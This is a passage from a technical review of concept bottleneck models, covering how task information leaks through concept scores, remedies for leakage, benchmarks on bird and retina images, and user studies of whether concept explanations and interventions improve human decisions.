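The measure can also miss leakage. With the lowest γ, measured leakage on Shapes3D fell to 2.5%, but the model still classified every shape correctly, whereas a model that passed on only yes-or-no concepts got about 30% right. Information about shape was evidently still leaking, but the measure counted the colours of the floor and walls and not the shape, which was the class being predicted.

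Interventions became more effective where leakage had been substantial. On some photographic datasets, correcting many concepts in a standard bottleneck could increase its error, while the repaired models at low and medium γ gained the most from corrections, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On AwA2, which had hardly any leakage before the repair, all the methods benefited about equally from corrections.

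### Other remedies

A simpler remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to f, which removes the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. Accounts of how well this works conflict. Cagliyan and colleagues, citing a 2022 study by Havasi and colleagues, say that models with independently trained halves and rounded concepts resist leakage much better. Sinha and Zhang, citing a 2021 study by Mahinpei and colleagues, say that rounded concepts leak significantly more. The first view is easier to explain, because a rounded value can carry at most one bit. But a hundred rounded values can still encode a species in their pattern of errors, particularly if joint training rewards useful errors.

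Other remedies provide a separate place for the extra information. Some models add unlabelled units to the bottleneck, and others pass the image to the final predictor through a side channel. Koh and colleagues warn that users then can't cleanly change a single concept, because the side channel may also carry it. Adding a channel also doesn't by itself remove anything from the named units. Almudévar and colleagues suggest combining an extra unit with their penalty, so that the named units hold only their own concepts and the extra unit holds whatever else the task needs.

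Concept embedding models can leak more information because each concept is a vector. Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage of 43.2% on MPI3D and 27.2% on CIFAR-10, well above the standard bottleneck's. On Shapes3D, the embedding models leaked slightly less than the standard bottleneck. Stammer and colleagues argue that leakage in AnyBottle is bounded because every concept is a single non-negative number. The bound is loose, since the leakage in the black-wing example requires only one such number.

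Cagliyan and colleagues call their caption model free of leakage by construction. The text classifier never sees the picture and has no influence on how the captions are written, but the captioning model may recognise a species and describe its textbook features even if they are not visible. To test interventions, the researchers added the most important phrase for the correct class to each caption, which raised accuracy on the 20 most difficult bird species from 41.7% to 55.5%. They chose the phrase by looking up the right answer, so the test shows that the classifier responds to the text, but not how much a person would improve accuracy by describing what they see.

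### Better concepts or leaked information

A gain in task accuracy is more likely to come from better concepts if the concept predictions improve too. In He and colleagues' comparison on birds, the model with rounded concepts identified the species correctly 70.8% of the time, the standard bottleneck 75.2% and the concept embedding model 79.9%. All three predicted the concepts with 96% to 97% accuracy, so better concept predictions can't explain much of the nine-point difference. Some of it may come from legitimate information about uncertainty, and the rest probably comes from details that the concept names don't mention.

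Joint training on birds is a less clear case. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, it reduced species error from about 24% to 19.9% and attribute error from 3.4% to 3.1%. The sequential model could also use any information its concept layer leaked, but it did no better than the independent model. Error fell only when the species labels could change the concept layer during training. The improvement could come from leakage, or from better attribute predictions where they matter most for identifying species.

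Published accuracies are even harder to compare when the underlying networks differ. Cagliyan and colleagues list accuracies on CUB of 58.6% for a label-free bottleneck from 2023 and 86.7% for one from 2026, but they caution against comparing the two directly because the older model uses a convolutional network and the newer one uses a vision transformer.

A more direct test is to replace the concepts with random words. With enough concept scores, a linear predictor can reconstruct the original activations whatever the vectors mean. In the example with activations (3, 2), the scores were 3 for the beak and 3.4 for the feathers. The first activation equals the first score, and the second is (3.4 − 0.6 × 3)/0.8 = 2. The predictor can recover both activations this way even if the vectors are named "Tuesday" and "umbrella". Earlier studies found that random words can match carefully chosen concepts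 once the number of words is about half the number of activations.

The 2026 study by De Santis and colleagues therefore compares models that use equally few concepts per decision. They rank the concepts by the size of their contribution to a class score and count how many it takes to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 6, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, it takes four concepts. With an average of five concepts per decision, their autoencoder-based bottleneck correctly identified 73.7% of the birds, against 69.1% for the best earlier method they tested and 76.7% for the original network. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 72.2%, against 62.2% for a label-free bottleneck.

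The same study found a severe leak in VLG-CBM (2024), which marks each concept only in pictures of the classes it belongs to, so learning a concept is almost the same as learning the class. With random words as concepts, the method nearly matched the original network on CUB while using one or two concepts per decision. In the caption paper, Cagliyan and colleagues put their discovered concepts into VLG-CBM's evaluation procedure and gained about half a percentage point on the same bird dataset. That gain is poor evidence of better concepts if the procedure hardly responds to what the concepts mean.

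De Santis and colleagues also ran the random-word test on their own model. With three to five concepts per decision, the real concepts did clearly better than random words, so at least that gain in accuracy depends on what the concepts mean. With ten or more, the difference largely disappeared. Even with few concepts, random words scored far above chance.

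## Testing concept explanations with benchmarks and people

A test can compare a concept explanation with human annotations, with the network, or with what people can do after seeing it. A good result on one comparison is weak evidence of good results on the other two.

Suppose a classifier recognises parrots mainly by the leaves around them. An explanation that names "leaves" is faithful to this network. Annotators asked what makes a bird a parrot will write "hooked beak" and "green feathers", so a false explanation that names the beak scores higher against their labels than the faithful one. An engineer deciding whether to use the classifier on photographs from an indoor aviary needs to know that it relies on leaves.

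An explanation may therefore disagree with annotations because it is wrong, or because it correctly describes a network that does not work the way people do. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the explanation with the network, for example by measuring fidelity or editing the input. Annotations are a fairer test of the narrower claim that a concept is present in the input. If an explanation lists a hooked beak as present, the photograph should contain one, whether or not the network uses it.

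### A benchmark on bird photographs

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, compared post-hoc concept bottlenecks with human annotations. They built theirs from a network trained on the CUB bird photographs, with concept activation vectors for 112 attributes and a linear predictor for the 200 species. Their three metrics cover importance, presence and location:

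- The concept global importance metric takes a concept's weights for all 200 species and computes their cosine similarity with the annotators' values for the same species. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.
- The concept existence metric takes the concepts that contribute most to one prediction and gives the share that the annotators labelled as present. A concept's contribution is its score for the picture multiplied by its weight for the predicted species.
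- The concept location metric gives the share of the top concepts whose heatmap covers the right part of the bird. CUB records the centre of 12 body parts, such as the beak and the throat, and the researchers could match 89 of the 112 concepts to one of them.

The heatmap for a concept was the average of the channels' activation maps, each multiplied by that channel's weight in the concept vector.

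The importance scores varied widely, and quite a few were negative, including −0.63 for "black eye colour". For some species, such as the spotted catbird, the weights were almost nothing like the annotations.

This metric does not measure faithfulness. The weights are the model's final predictor, so they describe exactly how the model combines its concept scores. They also need not match the annotations when many species share a concept. If four species all have black eyes, the annotations are (1, 1, 1, 1), but equal weights would not help tell the species apart. A predictor might use (2, −1, −2, 1) instead, and the weights' similarity to the annotations would be 0.

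The existence scores are easier to interpret. For each of three ranking methods, the table gives the share of top-ranked concepts that were present, calculated over the whole test set.

| Concepts ranked by | Top concept | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 39.2% | 37.9% | 37.1% |
| Concept score | 84.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Weight × score | 49.3% | 44.3% | 41.2% |

The last row is the relevant one for explaining a prediction. The most important concept was present only about half the time overall, and 55.4% of the time when the model named the right species. For one American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat", and "black throat" was also in the top five.

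Some of these apparent mistakes may be legitimate. If the score for "white throat" is −3 and its weight for the redstart is −2, the contribution is +6, so the lack of a white throat counts in favour of a redstart. The metric treats this as an error, which could explain part of the gap between the second row, where the highest-scoring concepts were usually present, and the third. The explanation would still mislead a user, since a bare list headed by "white throat" suggests that the bird has one.

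The location scores are the most damaging. The researchers marked the most active part of each heatmap and checked whether it contained the centre of the correct body part.

| Share of the picture marked | Top concept in the right place | Expected from a randomly placed region |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| One half | 59.0% | 50% |

The last column is simple arithmetic for a random region, and this comparison makes the heatmaps look better than they are. Birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so a region that always covered the middle would probably do better than a random one. The heatmap for "grey leg" on a nuthatch covered the whole body, and one for "blue crown" marked the area around the leg.

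Aysel and colleagues blame such failures partly on properties that occur together, such as having hooves and eating grass. They describe their metrics as sanity checks, not as measures of how useful an explanation is. They expect a bottleneck trained on labels for every picture to do much better, although few datasets have such labels.

### Why the tests so often use birds

Poeta and colleagues' table of datasets lists 17 papers that use CUB and no more than four for any other dataset. The table has 30 entries, but many are of little use for testing whether a model has the right concepts. Eleven have no concept labels, and researchers extracted the concepts with their own procedures. Broden has concept labels but no separate task to predict. Four of the 13 image datasets consist of tiny pictures of digits or clothes, and in one of these the concept is the digit and the task is to say whether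 it is odd or even.

There are even fewer datasets for data other than images. CEBaB, the collection of edited restaurant reviews, is the only text dataset in the survey with explicit concept labels. The only video dataset with predefined concepts is BDD-OIA, which shows driving scenes. Only four of the surveyed methods came with a new dataset.

The main obstacle is the amount of labelling required. Labelling C concepts in N pictures takes up to C × N decisions, or about 1.3 million for CUB's 112 attributes and 11,788 photographs. Labelling each of the 200 species once and copying the labels to all its pictures takes only 112 × 200 = 22,400 decisions.

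Labelling concepts by species rather than by image weakens any test that relies on the labels. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, point out that a bird photographed from behind may be labelled "striped breast". The existence metric then measures only whether a concept fits the species, and a model that correctly reported no visible breast would score lower.

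### Blacking out parts of a retina

One can also disturb the input and record how the concept scores change, which requires no more labels. *ConceptSMILE* did this with 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public collections. The concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Two systems supplied the concept scores. MedSAM outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, answered a fixed question about the concepts.

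The researchers divided each photograph into about seven segments, blacked out 50 different combinations of them and recorded how far each concept score moved. They then fitted a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts this change from the list of missing segments. Altered pictures that stayed closer to the original counted for more in the fit. From this they derived five measures:

- Attribution accuracy is high if the segments that the surrogate ranks as important contain the structure in question.
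- Fidelity measures how well the surrogate predicts the changes in the concept score.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between how much relevant evidence is missing and how far the score moves.
- Stability is the overlap between the explanations before and after adding a date or a hospital logo to the picture.
- Consistency is high if repeated runs on the same picture give similar results.

The surrogate accounted for 85% of the variation in MedSAM's scores but only about 51% for Qwen. Faithfulness depended on the concept. Qwen's correlation for blood vessels was between 0.58 and 0.71 in the four collections and statistically significant in all of them, while its correlation for lesions was between 0.18 and 0.45 and never significant. Under one way of weighting the pictures, MedSAM's correlations were significant in only three of the twelve combinations of concept and collection, two of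 which involved lesions.

Anatomy may partly explain the vessel result. Vessels run across most of the retina, so blacking out almost any segment removes some of them, whereas the optic disc lies in one or two segments.

Stability varied just as much. When a date was added to the image, MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc overlapped with the originals by 0.96 to 0.98 out of 1. With the logo, the overlap fell to 0.45 in one collection. Qwen's explanations for lesions barely changed when a date was added, but those for the optic disc mostly scored between 0.43 and 0.67. High stability alone doesn't make an explanation good, because a system that ignored the image would also be perfectly stable.

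The audit's results also depend on how it weights the altered pictures. The researchers tried weighting them by two different measures of distance from the original. In one collection, Qwen's attribution accuracy for blood vessels was 55% with the first measure and 5% with the second. Anyone using the method to approve or reject a medical system would first have to justify their choice of measure.

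The study supports the inventors' advice to check each concept separately instead of certifying a whole system. But the experiment tested only whether a concept score depends on the right part of the picture. It involved no diagnosis, so it could not show whether any medical prediction depends on the concept.

### Concepts that people recognise

Poeta and colleagues also record whether the paper behind each method included a study with people. Their evaluation tables list 40 methods, a slightly different set from the 42 they classify, and only 14 of the 40 had such a study. These were eight of the 16 post-hoc methods and six of the 24 models built around concepts, including just one of the nine supervised models in that group. The original concept bottleneck, the concept embedding model and the post-hoc bottleneck all lack a study with people, although a large part of their appeal is that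 people can read and correct their concepts.

Most of these studies tested whether people could understand the concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 people an odd-one-out test for ACE, their clustering method. Each question showed six image segments, five from one concept and one intruder. Participants found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts people had labelled by hand. In another task, they compared a group of ACE's segments with a group of random segments from the same class, and chose ACE's group as more meaningful 95% of the time. They agreed much less when asked to name the groups.

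The odd-one-out test can hardly distinguish a good method from a better one when scores are this close to 100%. ACE also keeps only the segments nearest to the centre of each cluster, which makes the groups look more uniform than the network's activations are. A coherent group also doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because any network that places similar pictures close together would produce groups that people find coherent, including groups that have no effect on the output.

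The matching test that Zhang and colleagues used for ICE is harder, because participants choose among several concepts from the same class. *ConEx* (2026) describes a version with 58 people that also compares the short descriptions they write. Different people's descriptions of one concept should be similar, while descriptions of two concepts from the same class should differ. The second requirement matters because a method could return "bird", "animal" and "feathered animal" for one class, and people would recognise all three without learning much.

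Recognisable concepts are also of little use if there are too many of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to find an explanation's concepts in photographs and to use explanations to predict a model's output. Participants found it harder to identify the relevant concepts as the list grew. The researchers put the practical upper limit at 32 concepts, while many methods use hundreds or thousands. A bottleneck with a large dictionary can still keep each explanation within this limit if each decision depends on only a few concepts, but its user can no longer read the whole model.

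### Predicting what a network will do

In a more demanding test, people see explanations and then predict the network's output on new pictures. Fel and colleagues used this test to compare CRAFT with pixel heatmaps on three classification problems. People made significantly better predictions with CRAFT's concepts on two of the problems but not on the third, so a method that helps with one classifier may not help with another.

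This is stronger evidence than an odd-one-out test, because an explanation that does not describe the network should not help anyone predict it. The earlier experiments in which people had to detect a network's reliance on a caption or a black border provide the same kind of evidence. These experiments all test what people know about the model, but a doctor or a customer service clerk usually has to decide a particular case correctly, using advice from a model that is sometimes wrong.

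### Making better decisions

Few studies have measured this directly. Bogani and colleagues describe one by Das and colleagues (2023), in which people played two games, practised with concept explanations and then played again unaided. Their play improved, but each condition had only 15 participants. The experiment also tested explanations as training, not as support during a decision.

Furby and colleagues ran two experiments with bottleneck models in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025). In the first, people with expertise in dermatology classified images correctly 75% of the time when they could see and correct the concepts, and 81.7% of the time when they also had heatmaps. In the second, lay people played blackjack with advice from a model. The model's accuracy mattered most, and correcting concepts raised people's accuracy only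 when the model was poor. The researchers found no statistically significant gain in accuracy from corrections, but with 13 people per condition, the blackjack study could have detected only a large effect. They also warn that corrections can lead people to trust a model too much.

Bogani and colleagues ran two much larger experiments, with 363 and 342 people. In the first, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, they decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items with one of four levels of support, ranging from no help to a bottleneck model whose concepts they could change. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

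| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts the user can change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from having a model's answer. The differences among the three kinds of support were not statistically significant in either experiment. For birds, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no help. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 80% of the time, only three percentage points below the best result.

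The concepts helped more when the model was wrong about an email. Participants were right on 55% of those items when they saw only the model's answer and on 68% when they also saw the concepts, although the statistical evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.047). Concepts that did not fit the email may have made people suspicious of the answer.

The evidence for letting people change the concepts comes mainly from the bird task. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. After the researchers excluded them, the group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for participants shown only the answer (p = 0.049). The comparison is uneven, though, because the exclusion probably removed less attentive participants from only one group. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference on the email task, so motivation is unlikely to be the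 whole explanation. But it could still explain a result this close to the significance threshold, particularly if effort helps more on an unfamiliar task.

People did use the feature sensibly. In the bird experiment, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. For emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are harder to judge, the figures were 22% and 9%. Even with only six concepts on the screen, people left most of the model's mistakes uncorrected. Simulated corrections, like those of Koh and colleagues, don't account for these oversights.

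The researchers also picked bird photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, so the concepts were easier to judge than in most CUB photographs. Based on the two experiments, they recommend bottleneck models when users find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to see, and users are willing to interact with the model.

Participants who changed concepts also trusted the model a little less on one point. In both experiments, they were less inclined than people who saw only the answer to agree that the model could outperform a novice. The researchers suggest that inaccurate concepts undermine trust. Lower trust may have been appropriate, since the model was wrong on one item in five and these participants had been correcting its mistakes.
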